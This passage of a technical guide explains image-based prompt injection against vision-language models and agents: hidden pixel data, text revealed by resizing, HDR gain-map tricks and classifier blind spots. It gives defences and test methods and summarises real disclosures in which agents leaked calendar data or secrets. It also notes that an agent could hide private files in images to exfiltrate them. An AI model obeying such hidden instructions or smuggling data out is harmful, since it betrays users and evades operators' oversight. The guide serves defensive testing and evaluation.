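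An operator rarely knows which method someone used to hide data, so the near-perfect scores are a best case. Even with those scores, most flags will be false alarms if hidden data is rare, as with image-scaling attacks. With hidden data, though, looking at the flagged pictures would not help a reviewer decide which flags are right.

### What compression and resizing destroy

Removing hidden data is often easier than finding it. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of waves and rounds their strengths. After decoding, many pixel values differ from the originals by 1 or more, which scrambles their lowest bits. A message stored in those bits is lost once half of them are wrong. Resizing has a similar effect because averaging pixels does not preserve the lowest bits of each one.

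A normalized copy saved as a PNG can retain every hidden bit if it keeps the original size. To remove the data, a service has to resize the picture, compress it as a JPEG or set the lowest bit of each value to zero. Zeroing changes each value by at most 1 and removes a message stored only in those bits, but a message that a neural network has spread through larger changes may remain.

Sun and colleagues found that heavy compression on some social media platforms could destroy hidden data, but the data survived lighter processing. Some hiding methods can learn to withstand a platform's compression if training simulates its effects.

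Robust watermarks survive for a related reason. They carry a very short message, such as an identifier for the image generator, and repeat it across the whole picture. Suppose a 100-bit watermark uses all 36 million colour values of the photograph. Each bit then has N = 360,000 values behind it. If the watermark shifts each value by a = 1 level, in a pattern the decoder knows, and the picture itself varies by σ = 50 levels, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is:

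a · √N / σ = 1 · 600 / 50 = 12

If compression weakens the pattern to a third of its original strength, the figure is still 4, and the decoder will rarely misread a bit. Designers reduce errors further by placing the watermark in coarser detail, which JPEG keeps, and by adding error correction.

Methods that withstand distortion can hide much less data. A hundred bits hold about 12 characters, while the lowest bits can hold several novels. When Sun and colleagues used HiDDeN, one of these methods, to hide whole sentences, it recovered none of them exactly, and about 22% of the bits were wrong. Ordinary processing will therefore tend to remove long hidden messages and leave short watermarks in place, which suits a service that uses watermarks to recognize generated images.

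### When hidden data matters to an AI system

Hidden data becomes a risk to an AI system when something can decode it, most clearly when an agent can run code. A web page might contain an instruction for a coding agent to run a particular script on an image, and the script might extract text that no image check had detected. That instruction still has to reach the agent in readable form, so it can be caught at that point. The script's output needs the same checks as any other outside text.

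Hidden pixel data can also carry information out of a system. Sun and colleagues describe insiders who hid confidential documents in ordinary photos to evade data-loss filters. An agent with access to private files and an image library could do the same, on its own or because of an injected instruction. Recompressing outgoing images would remove most large messages, but not a short one designed to survive recompression.

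Some evidence suggests that a model can take part in the decoding. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models recovered harmful requests from innocent-looking images with the help of error correction. *Invisible Injections* (2025) presents hidden prompts in pixel data as a way to influence VLMs directly.

The direct claim is doubtful because a provider that shrinks a picture destroys most lowest-bit messages before the model gets them, and ordinary training is unlikely to teach a model to read an arbitrary hidden code. A convincing test would compare images carrying the message with images carrying random bits of the same strength, use the provider's real image processing, and show that the model's answers change with the content of the message. Without these controls, a changed answer could come from the altered pixels alone or from normal variation between runs.

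Faint text deserves more of an operator's effort than hidden data, because models read it in several independent studies and followed its instructions in some. For a model that cannot run code, resizing or recompressing uploads is a proportionate precaution against hidden data. A steganalysis detector is easier to justify where agents handle both untrusted images and code, and its flags are more useful for choosing which of an agent's actions to review than for blocking images.

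## Testing whether the classifier and the model see the same image

Each check described so far looks for one known cause of difference, such as skipped pixels, a hidden shape or faint text. An operator also needs a general test, because a new model version or an image tool missing from the inventory can make the classifier's and the model's views of an image differ again. "The same image" can mean four different things, and each meaning has its own test.

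| Level | What has to match | Test | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | The bytes each component receives | Hashes of the files | The decoded picture |
| Same pixels | The array that enters each model | Hashes of logged input arrays | What each model can make out |
| Same recognizable content | The words and objects each component can make out | Neutral charts with text graded by size and contrast | The judgement of that content |
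| Same verdict | The decision | Labelled images | The reason for the decision |

The result at one level doesn't determine the result at the next. For example, two files that differ in a single byte of metadata can decode to the same pixels. A safety classifier and the model it protects usually have different input sizes, so for most services the realistic goal is that both receive the same recognizable content. The file and pixel tests are still worth running because they take little compute, give exact results, and help locate the step where a difference began.

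### Comparing files and arrays

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the input changes. The operator should hash the file when the service passes it to each component, not when the upload arrives. If the classifier's hash differs from the guarded model's, some step after the upload has recompressed, converted or replaced the file.

Files with matching hashes can still produce different pixels, because JPEG decoders differ slightly. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) describes "silent errors", in which an evaluation runs normally but some predictions are wrong because the software prepared the images differently. For example, OpenCV returns the blue channel first, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use red first, so a model can receive an image with red and blue swapped. *SysNoise* (2023)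 reports that many hardware decoders use a video format that separates brightness from colour, and that switching decoders between training and use lowers accuracy.

To compare pixels, the operator saves each model's input array in a format that stores the numbers exactly. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* used numeric array files instead of JPEGs for this purpose. Cakiroglu and colleagues hashed the complete input, including the array, its data type and shape, and every other field the image processor passes on. They also changed one field at a time to confirm that the hash changed. This check is worth copying because a hash that omits a field can match when the inputs differ.

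If both pipelines log a hash of the image array after decoding, flattening and resizing, the first stage where the hashes differ contains the step to examine. The last hash should come before the software rescales pixel values for a particular model, because models use different scales and later hashes would differ even for identical pictures.

If two inputs match exactly, no model can distinguish them. Cakiroglu and colleagues also proved that if the inputs differ at all, some model could distinguish them, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that a detail failed to reach the model. The model's answers don't prove it either, because a model that never received a detail behaves like one that received it and didn't use it.

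The same work gives a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a test set consists of pairs, each with one violating and one harmless image, and a share κ of the pairs become identical before they reach the classifier. The average accuracy over both images then cannot exceed:

1 − κ/2

If 20% of the pairs become identical, no classifier behind that resizing step can exceed 90%, however well trained.

### Measuring what each component can make out

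When the classifier and the model have different input sizes, the operator can use a chart that breaks no policy to compare what each can recognize. A suitable chart has rows of random codes in decreasing letter heights, repeated at several contrasts, for each component to transcribe. Random codes work better than words because a model can guess a word from a few letters.

The typeface should be plain, because with a decorative font an operator could mistake a reading problem for a loss of resolution. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared how well models answered questions given as typed text and as pictures of text, at font sizes from 9 to 48 points. Very small type widened the gap for most models, and so did brush-style lettering.

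The usual summary is the threshold at which a component succeeds half the time. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues estimated it for contrast by fitting a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

P is the chance of detection at contrast c, α sets where the curve rises and β sets how steeply it rises. The threshold is α · (ln 2)^(1/β). An operator can fit the same curve with letter height in place of contrast, without access to the model's internals. The prompt should stay the same across comparisons because the wording of a question can change the result. Transcription also avoids a weakness of yes-or-no questions, which make a model that always answers "yes" look very sensitive.

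The measured threshold provides a check on the inventory:

expected threshold in the upload = smallest readable height in the model's view × scaling ratio

Models differ in the smallest letters they can read, so the operator should first measure each model's limit on an image that is already the model's input size. If that limit is 5 pixels for both models below, the expected limits in the original image follow from the scaling ratios. For the 4000 by 3000 photograph in the inventory example, the ratio is 1.8 for a current Claude model, so letters should be legible from a height of about 9 pixels. For a Gemma 3 model without crops, the vertical ratio is 3.3, so the letters should be legible from about 17 pixels. If the Claude model can read only letters at least 25 pixels high, another component is probably shrinking the image first.

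A few trials give only a rough estimate. The Wilson interval shows the range of success rates compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model reads 18 of 20 codes, the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

The trials also have to be independent, so an operator should use a new code for each one. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four commercial models on eye charts made of the letter E turned in different directions. When all 61 letters on a chart pointed the same way, the models usually gave one answer for the whole chart. Such a chart provides little more information than a single letter, so the study's intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each letter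 were a separate trial.

Their results also show why repeated identical answers are weak evidence. In its fast mode, Gemini gave the same answer throughout on 96% of the uniform charts but identified only 43.0% of letters correctly across the test.

People and models can recognize different things in identical pixels. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* tested six models on two-layer images containing sharply outlined text and softly shaded text. At 512 by 512 pixels, the models read the outlined text in 80% to nearly 100% of cases but the shaded text in at most 1%, although people could also read the shaded text. At 64 by 64, the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases, and neither people nor models could read the outlined text. A test chart with only sharp black letters would not have revealed the models' difficulty with shaded text at 512 by 512.

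To measure the effect of image size alone, an operator has to hold everything else constant. *MM-OptBench* (2026) did this with three VLMs on 780 optimization-modelling tasks, using the same prompts, output limits and scoring code throughout. It also reran the full-size condition alongside the others, in case the models changed between tests.

| Width and height, relative to the original | Average accuracy |
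|---|---|
| 100% | 16.1% |
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 2.4% |

Reducing the width and height by a fifth did not measurably reduce accuracy on average, but reducing them by four-fifths removed most of it. Two components can therefore have somewhat different input sizes without any practical effect. The operator needs to find the size at which the content that matters to the service disappears.

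### Comparing verdicts

Labelled images show whether a component decides correctly, but a wrong decision is poor evidence that it saw a different image. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on the same 400 generated images, which two people had labelled. The classifiers agreed with the final labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The two people had also disagreed with each other on some images before discussing them.

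The study reports their initial agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two people scored 0.786, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when violations are rare. If a person and a classifier each flag 2% of uploads independently, they still agree on about 96% of them, even though their kappa is zero.

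A classifier can itself miss many harmful images. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma 2 on generated images that participants had identified as harmful, and it rated 55.5% of them safe. The test used only the classifier's three default categories (violence, sexual content and dangerous content), so some of the images may have been harmful in ways those categories don't cover. An operator who saw only the 55.5% figure could easily blame the input size for misses that a larger input would not fix.

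### Separating a difference in view from a difference in judgement

The swapped-view control runs the classifier twice on each labelled image, once on the classifier's own view and once on the guarded model's view. The classifier, policy and flagging threshold stay the same, so a change in the verdict comes from the change in view.

The following numbers are invented. An operator tests 200 violating images and gets these results:

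| | Caught in the model's view | Missed in the model's view | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in the classifier's own view | 145 | 5 | 150 |
| Missed in the classifier's own view | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The classifier catches 75% of the violations when given its own view of the images and 90% when given the model's view. The difference in view therefore accounts for 15 percentage points of the misses, and the classifier misses the other 10 points even with the model's view. A larger input or extra crops could recover much of the 15 points, but reducing the other 10 requires retraining or a different classifier.

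The five images caught only in the classifier's own view might contain coarse shapes that are easier to recognize at a small size. The service would miss them if it screened only the model's view, whereas screening both views would catch 185 of the 200 images.

The uncertainty depends on the 40 images whose verdict changed. With b = 35 and c = 5, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 30²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.03

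The view clearly matters in this example, but its share is uncertain, at about 15 points with a 95% range of about 9 to 21.

The operator also needs to put harmless images through the same two runs, because a classifier that flags more of everything in the larger view would catch more violations without being any better at telling them from harmless images. The operator should set a threshold for each view that gives the same false positive rate, then compare how many violations the classifier catches in each view.

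The control works only if the model's view reaches the classifier intact. If the operator gives ShieldGemma 2 a picture of 2212 by 1659 pixels, its software shrinks the picture to 896 by 896, and the classifier receives almost the same input as before. The operator could then wrongly conclude that the view makes no difference. The operator can instead cut the picture into six overlapping squares of 896 pixels and count it as caught if the classifier flags any of them. This gives six chances of a false alarm, and a cut can separate a weapon from the person holding it, so the harmless images are especially important here. Differences in background colour, orientation or animation frame are easier to test because the alternative picture needs no extra resolution.

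Shen and colleagues ran a version of this control in their study of HDR photos. Six commercial moderation services flagged all 100 test pictures when given the HDR version as an ordinary image, and none when given the original file with its harmless standard image. The difference came entirely from which version the services saw. However, the researchers had chosen pictures that all six services could detect when shown openly, so the test could not measure how often the services miss content they do see. An operator who wants to measure both causes of misses should not select images this way.

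Qu and colleagues ran a related control by giving classifiers hateful words and symbols in plain form. The best classifier, Q16, reached an accuracy of 69.6% on the words and 84.6% on the symbols, compared with 20.9% and 24.5% when the same kinds of message were hidden in scenes. Hiding the messages therefore lowered accuracy by about 49 points for words and 60 for symbols, while Q16 missed about 30% of the words and 15% of the symbols even in plain form. A plain message is clearer than any view of the scene, so 49 and 60 points are optimistic estimates of how much accuracy a better view could recover.

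### When a vendor hides its preprocessing

An operator who can't log a vendor's input array can still control and test much of what reaches the model. The first step is to shrink the image to the model's documented size before sending it, as Anthropic recommends, so the vendor doesn't have to resize it.

Token counts provide a second check. OpenAI's calculator gives an image's expected dimensions and token count. The operator can compare that count with the number of tokens billed, after subtracting those for the prompt's text. Rounding can cause a difference of one token, but a larger difference suggests that the inventory has the wrong rule or setting. A match supports the expected size but does not rule out changed colours or a poor resampling method.

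An operator can also work out the scale from coordinates. Claude returns positions in pixels of the resized image, so the operator can ask it to locate a mark whose position in the upload is known and compare the two. In Anthropic's example of a scanned page 1,075 pixels wide, a point 537.5 pixels from the left becomes 462 after resizing, a ratio of 0.86, which matches the expected width of 924. Models do not locate points perfectly, so the operator should average the ratios from several marks.

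*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial models' answers to neutral pictures to infer hidden resizing, and suggests placing markers near the edges to test for cropping. A different short code in each corner of the chart is enough for a routine check. If the model reads the codes in the middle but misses all four in the corners, the service may have cropped the image.

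These tests should use the same route as the live service. When Wasif and colleagues tested Claude on their eye charts with the same detailed prompt, its accuracy was 98.6% through the programming interface but 71.7% in the consumer chat product's fast mode and 73.8% in its reasoning mode. Almost all of the gap came from the chart whose letters pointed up, which Claude read perfectly through the programming interface but almost never read correctly in the chat product's fast mode.

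That pattern does not look like a general loss of detail, which should have affected every chart. The two routes may also have differed in model version, system instructions and sampling settings, and the researchers could not separate these causes. A score measured through the API may therefore not hold for a chat product.

Moderation services are harder to test because many return only scores. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, its image moderation model accepts files up to 20 megabytes. OpenAI can also return moderation scores for a model's input in the same request that generates the answer. This helps ensure that both models start from the same upload, but they could still resize it differently.

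If a service returns only scores, the operator can run a labelled set at several sizes and record how the scores change. Scores may drop because detail is lost, because the classifier has difficulty judging small content, or both, so a drop does not directly reveal the input size. Repeating the test is still useful for monitoring, because a sudden shift on the same files means the vendor has changed something. If a classifier accepts custom policies, the operator can try a harmless one, such as a ban on a particular random code, and turn the reading chart into a yes-or-no test.

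### Comparing text across sizes

Charts and labelled images test the system in advance, but a live service needs to compare versions of each upload. ScaleGuard is a detector that looks for text a model can read only after the image is shrunk. Zhao and colleagues tested it on their own altered images.

ScaleGuard compares a 512 by 512 pixel view of an image with nine smaller views, made at three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) with three resampling methods (area averaging, bicubic and Lanczos). It rejects the image if text that is absent from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. Two settings control how many views must agree and how similar their transcripts must be. The researchers chose both settings using 30 altered and 30 clean images, allowing at most 5% of the clean images to be rejected, and then kept the settings fixed.

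| | First test | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images rejected | 28 of 70 (40%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Clean images rejected | 0 of 70 | 0 of 40 |
| Attack success without ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 42.5% |
| Attack success with ScaleGuard | 24.3% | 15.0% |

ScaleGuard rejected fewer than half of the altered images, but some of those it missed would have failed anyway. In the first test, 43 images worked without ScaleGuard and 17 still worked with it, so it stopped about 60% of the effective ones.

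For the second test, the researchers gave the attacker access to the frozen detector and one round of adaptation. ScaleGuard then stopped 11 of the 17 effective images, or about 65%. With so few images, the fall in the overall rejection rate from 40% to 27.5% could be due to chance. One round is also a mild test, since a determined attacker could adapt many times.

Generic filters barely helped. In a separate comparison on 100 images, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time with area averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking. None of these filters removes the coarse shapes that form the text.

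The results depend partly on how strictly the researchers judged whether a model had recovered the text. Under a stricter rule, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% after adaptation. Only seven images in the adapted test worked without the defence, too few to establish the improvement with confidence. All the defence tests used one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL.

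The threat declines quickly as the size of the small view increases. Zhao and colleagues tested the same 300 images on four commercial VLMs and counted those whose text a model missed at 512 pixels but read at a smaller size.

| Width and height of the smaller view | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

At 128 pixels, results ranged from 7.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 224 pixels and above, no model exceeded 10.7%. Current commercial models usually receive much larger views than these, so the risk is greatest when a model is given a small thumbnail or a heavily reduced preview.

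ScaleGuard requires ten views per image, and the researchers did not report how long this takes. A service whose models never receive a view smaller than several hundred pixels would probably gain little from running it on every upload. If small views are unavoidable, the operator could check only the sizes and resampling methods the service uses, but would have to measure detection again because the published results are for all nine small views together.

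### Comparing the standard and HDR versions

The other defence compares the two versions of a photo that contains a gain map. A site that displays HDR photos needs this defence, but a service that removes gain maps from its normalized copies does not. Shen and colleagues compare the content of the two versions directly, because checking each one for prohibited content would miss differences such as a changed email address or price when neither contains any.

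A simple subtraction of pixel values would flag almost every genuine HDR photo, since the format exists to change brightness. The researchers first convert both versions to a logarithmic scale and subtract the smoothed local average. This removes most of the shared change in brightness and keeps edges, texture and colour differences. They then calculate a disagreement score around each pixel:

d = 1 − (σ_XY + η) / √((σ_X² + η)(σ_Y² + η))

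X and Y are the processed versions, σ_X² and σ_Y² are their local variances, and σ_XY is their covariance, which is high when the same details appear in both. The constant η keeps the result stable in flat areas such as sky. The method limits the fraction to the range from 0 to 1, so d is 0 when the local structure of the two versions matches and 1 when they have no local structure in common.

The detector flags a photo if the highest score anywhere in it exceeds about 0.484, a threshold the researchers set using 220 harmless HDR images. It uses the highest score because an average would let a large unchanged background hide a one-character edit.

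| Test images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Whole picture replaced | 200 of 200 |
| Small edits, such as an email address or a price | 200 of 200 |
| Greyscale alterations | 200 of 200 |
| Original camera photos | 1 of 134 |

The detector also remained effective when the attacker knew how it worked. In 100 further cases with small text changes, only one evaded it while keeping different readable text in the two versions. This is much stronger evidence than ScaleGuard's single round of adaptation on 40 images, but it covers only one kind of change.

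The camera photos are a narrower test than the altered images. They came from review sites and eight phone models, and kept their original gain maps. Ordinary users also upload photos with stickers, captions and blurred faces, and some editing software leaves the old gain map in place. The detector may correctly flag those photos because the versions differ, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. A reviewer should therefore treat a flag as evidence of a mismatch and not assume there was an attack.

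Instead of blocking a flagged photo or holding it for review, the service can remove its gain map and show everyone the standard version that the classifier checked. A false alarm then only removes some HDR brightness, so a higher false positive rate is acceptable.

### What a small number of false alarms means

A test with no false alarms does not establish a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none among n harmless images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a reasonable upper limit:

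p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 70 clean images in ScaleGuard's first test, the limit on the false-positive rate is about 4%. At that rate, the detector would reject around 40,000 of every million harmless uploads.

| Test | False alarms | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleGuard, first test | 0 of 70 | 0% | 4.2% |
| ScaleGuard, after adaptation | 0 of 40 | 0% | 7.2% |
| HDR check, camera photos | 1 of 134 | 0.75% | 3.5% |

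The ScaleGuard counts should not simply be added together, because the second test reused some scene descriptions and its clean images may not be new. The HDR check's upper limit comes from the same reasoning, using the chance of at most one false alarm.

At the observed rate, the HDR check would produce about 7,500 alerts per million harmless HDR photos, and at the upper limit about 35,000. Both figures assume that the 134 photos resemble the service's own traffic. If one phone model writes unusual gain maps, most of its photos might trigger an alert, so testing more phones could be more informative than testing more photos from the same eight.

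An operator can get a better estimate of the false-alarm rate from ordinary uploads. With no false alarms among 3,000 harmless images, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, and with none among 30,000 it falls to 0.01%. The operator can run the detector on a random sample of uploads and inspect only the images it flags, since only those can be false alarms.

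## Protecting agents that act on what they see

When a safety classifier misses a prohibited picture, a moderator can usually still remove it. An agent that makes the same kind of mistake can send a payment or an email, or delete a file, and these actions may be impossible to undo. The user may not suspect a problem, because the picture looked normal on their screen.

An assistant can act on a different version of a document from the one its user approved. For example, a user might open an invoice, check the account number and tell the assistant to pay. The assistant works from its own copy of the page, which may show a different number or an extra line that the model treats as an instruction. Shen and colleagues demonstrated that a single HDR photo can hold two such versions. Resizing or faint text can have a similar effect.

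### From screenshot to click

An agent that operates a computer repeats a few steps until it finishes the task. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the guide to desktop control with Claude, describes the loop:

1. The operator's application takes a screenshot of the desktop, normally a virtual one that runs in isolation.
2. The application shrinks the screenshot if it exceeds the model's limits.
3. The model reads the screenshot along with the user's request and the record of earlier steps.
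4. The model chooses one or more actions, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
5. The application converts the coordinates, carries out the actions and takes another screenshot.

The model has no direct connection to the desktop. Every click passes through the application, so the operator can check or refuse it there.

A screenshot can mix text from many authors, such as an advertisement, a colleague's message and the user's own notes, and its pixels don't record who wrote what.

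The model can also plan several actions from one screenshot, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The page may change after the first click, so the later actions may rely on an outdated view. Anthropic tells developers to stop the sequence at the first failure. An application that asks a person to confirm important actions should ask before each one, because a single response can contain every step of a purchase.

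Browser agents receive still more versions of a page. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, Claude can request a screenshot, the page's visible text or its accessibility tree. The tree is a structured list of the page's links, buttons and fields, which browsers also provide to screen readers. One setting adds elements outside the visible part of the page. Claude can click an item in the tree by its reference, which keeps working when the layout shifts. But an item's label in the tree doesn't have to match the words a person sees, so an operator who screens only screenshots will miss some of what the model reads.

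Claude can also ask to zoom in, and the application returns an enlarged crop. If the application takes the crop from the original screen, small print that was blurred in the reduced screenshot becomes legible. The safety classifier therefore needs the zoomed crops and the page text as well as the screenshot.

### Converting sizes and coordinates

Suppose the desktop is 3840 by 2160 pixels. The largest version that fits the limits for Claude 4.7 and later is 2576 by 1449, which reaches both the limit on the longer side and the limit of 4,784 tokens. The factor is the same in both directions:

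s = 2576 / 3840 = 1449 / 2160 ≈ 0.67

Letters 14 pixels high on the desktop are 14 × 0.67 ≈ 9 pixels high in the model's view. The model also gives its click positions in that smaller view, so the application has to divide them by the same factor:

x_screen = x_model / s and y_screen = y_model / s

A button centred at (3000, 1800) on the desktop appears at about (2012, 1207) in the model's view. The table shows where the click lands if the application converts those coordinates back incorrectly.

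| Mistake | Position of the click |
|---|---|
| No conversion | (2012, 1207), nearly 1,000 pixels too far left and 600 too high |
| Using the factor for older Claude models, 0.38 | About (5310, 3180), off the screen |
| Using the height after padding, 1456 instead of 1449 | About (3000, 1791), 9 pixels too high |

The error from a missing conversion grows with distance from the top left corner. For a button at (60, 40), the error is only about 20 pixels across and 13 down, so a test on a menu in that corner could succeed while clicks elsewhere hit the wrong window. On a high-density display, the operating system may treat the same screen as 1920 by 1080 units. The application must then also divide by the display's scale factor of 2, which gives (1500, 900).

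A misplaced click is a safety problem even without an attacker, because "Cancel" and "Confirm" are often next to each other. If the log combines the original screenshot with coordinates that weren't converted to match it, an investigator will see the agent clicking on something it never touched.

The simplest remedy is a smaller desktop. Claude 4.7 and later models accept 1920 by 1080 unchanged, for 2,691 tokens instead of 4,784, and 1280 by 720 fits the older models. Here is the height of the same 14-pixel letters in each view:

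| Recipient | 3840 × 2160 desktop | 1920 × 1080 desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the screen | 14 | 14 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 9.4 | 14 |
| Older Claude models | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

On the larger desktop, a current Claude model can read a line that ShieldGemma 2 would probably miss. The smaller desktop doubles the height of the letters the classifier receives, although the classifier still squeezes them horizontally.

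### Why Claude's tools reject large screenshots

Anthropic's service normally shrinks an oversized image without notice, but its computer-use and browser-use tools reject an oversized screenshot or zoomed picture with an error. The likely reason is click accuracy, since an application could easily assume the wrong scaling factor if the service shrank the screenshot, but knows the factor if it has to do the shrinking itself. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, written for the 4.6 models and Opus 4.7, calls shrinking screenshots in advance the single most effective improvement.

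The rejection also helps with security because the application holds the same picture that the model receives, apart from padding and any format conversion. It can give that picture to the safety classifier, show it to the user and save it in the log. None of this would be reliable if a later step could resize the picture unnoticed.

For other images, the developer has to turn on the rejection option described earlier. Anthropic applies it to each image separately, so a developer can turn it on for a screenshot and still let the service shrink a logo in the same request. The service also rejects an image with this option on if it can't determine the image's dimensions. If the application supplied the images as links, the error message doesn't identify which one failed.

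Anthropic also counts returned screenshots towards the threshold of 20 images per request, so an agent can trigger the stricter size limit within a single task.

Google's computer-use tool for Gemini does not need the display size in the request. An operator who switches an agent between providers should therefore check the whole coordinate conversion, not just the scale factor.

### Three disclosures and the vendors' responses

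In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed that several products, including Google's Gemini apps and command-line tool, could follow instructions that appeared only after software had shrunk an image. In the command-line tool, the attack leaked the user's calendar data. The tool did not ask for confirmation because the default configuration for the add-on it used, from the automation service Zapier, approved every action in advance.

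Google's response is known only second-hand, through AllMind, a site that summarizes market news. According to AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk depended on a user switching off safeguards and was not a flaw in the default configuration. This and the research can both be true, since the automatic approval came with the add-on's defaults. But someone who accepts an add-on's defaults is unlikely to think of that as switching off a safeguard.

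The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google later changed the Gemini command-line tool so that users must explicitly trust a folder before the tool can use configuration files in it. The change closed one way for a planted file to run code on the user's machine. It doesn't address image resizing, but it reduces what other people's files can make the agent do.

The second disclosure came from Brave, which makes a competing browser. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser could act on screenshot text that the user could barely see. They informed Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published on October 21. Their timeline records no fix.

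The same report describes a flaw in another browser, Fellou, which followed visible instructions on a web page as soon as the user asked it to go there, so an attacker did not need to hide any text. Chaikin and Sahib trace both cases to browsers not separating the user's request from web content when they assemble the model's input. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but that protection does not apply to an assistant, which acts with the user's own access to all of them. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep agent sessions apart from ordinary browsing and open sites or read email through the agent only when the user explicitly asks.

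In the third case, coding agents followed instructions in a PNG file and exposed a project's passwords and keys. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes the attack, which the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, published in July. Two automated code reviewers had let the file through. They never open image files, according to OffSeq's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets*.

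The researchers had also given the reviewers the instruction as ordinary text. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that both reviewers immediately flagged it as a serious problem. Like the swapped-view control, this test suggests that the failure came from what the reviewers were shown, since they judged the instruction correctly when they received it. A better reviewing model would not help unless it also received the images.

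Malwarebytes recommends restricting agents' access to secrets, inspecting non-text attachments, and watching for unusual attempts to read passwords or configuration files. It does not mention a fix by any vendor.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

These disclosures show that an attack is possible, but none of the accounts gives a success rate over repeated trials. A useful rate would also have to separate three events that people often lump together. The model has to read the instruction, it has to try to follow it, and the application has to allow the action:

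P(harm) = P(reads) · P(tries | reads) · P(allowed | tries)

The evidence suggests that models are often much more likely to read hidden text than to act on it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, models read text that appeared only at small sizes in more than half of cases at 64 pixels, but their rate of harmful actions was only about 4%. The two figures come from different tests, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Earlier results on faint and tiny text show the same gap.

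A model can also detect something odd and carry on. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prepared answers to an algebra quiz. One version of the PDF contained a sixth problem that software could extract but that did not appear on the page. Both assistants recognized that the document was odd but solved the extra problem anyway. The test shows that an operator can't count on a model to stop and ask when it detects something suspicious. It is weak evidence of how the assistants would treat a request to send money, because solving one more algebra problem is harmless and close to what the user had asked for.

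Whether a model obeys also depends on the software around it. In the PNG tests, Claude Sonnet followed the instruction when run in the coding tools Cursor and Google's Antigravity, but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code, as did every other model the researchers tried there. They concluded that the tool mattered more than the model. The tool controls which files are loaded, which of them are presented as trusted and what the model may do next. A provider's safety score for a model therefore can't replace a test of the finished agent.

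An operator can measure the stages separately with harmless instructions, such as a clearly printed line that asks for a particular word in the agent's summary, or for a click on a dummy button. Suppose a test of 200 screenshots gives these invented results:

| Stage | Screenshots | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an instruction | 200 | – |
| The model can transcribe it | 160 | 80% |
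| The model tries to follow it | 24 | 15% |
| The application carries out the action | 6 | 25% |

The agent tried to follow the instruction in 12% of cases, but the application stopped most of those attempts, so the overall rate is 3%. That rate could quadruple if a developer later relaxes the application's limits, even with the same model. The operator should also look for attempts on screenshots that the model failed to transcribe, because partly legible text can still influence an answer.

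A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an agent obeys 1% of injected instructions and the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test with no failures in 200 trials doesn't prove the agent is safe, because the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, and a real attacker will pick the instructions that work best.

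The last stage is the easiest to test because it doesn't need a model. A short script can request every forbidden action and confirm that the application refuses each one. The result won't change unless somebody changes the code.

### Size limits and previews

Trail of Bits advises against searching for the safest resizing method, partly because attacks are not confined to the common methods. It first recommends not shrinking images and limiting upload dimensions instead. This works only if the upload limit is no higher than the model's own. Even if a service accepts 4000 by 3000 images and never resizes them, the provider may shrink them before the model sees them. For Claude, the operator can combine an upload limit with the option to reject oversized images.

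The limit forces people with large photographs or scanned plans to shrink or crop them before uploading. The software they use may skip pixels, but they can at least inspect the result. If the server must shrink images, the antialiased methods described earlier are a reasonable second choice.

The second recommendation is to show users a preview of exactly what the model receives, including in command-line and programming tools. Google's Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from a smaller one. The preview has to come from the array the application sends. If the browser makes its own small copy of the upload, it may use a different resampling method and show a picture that differs from the one the model receives.

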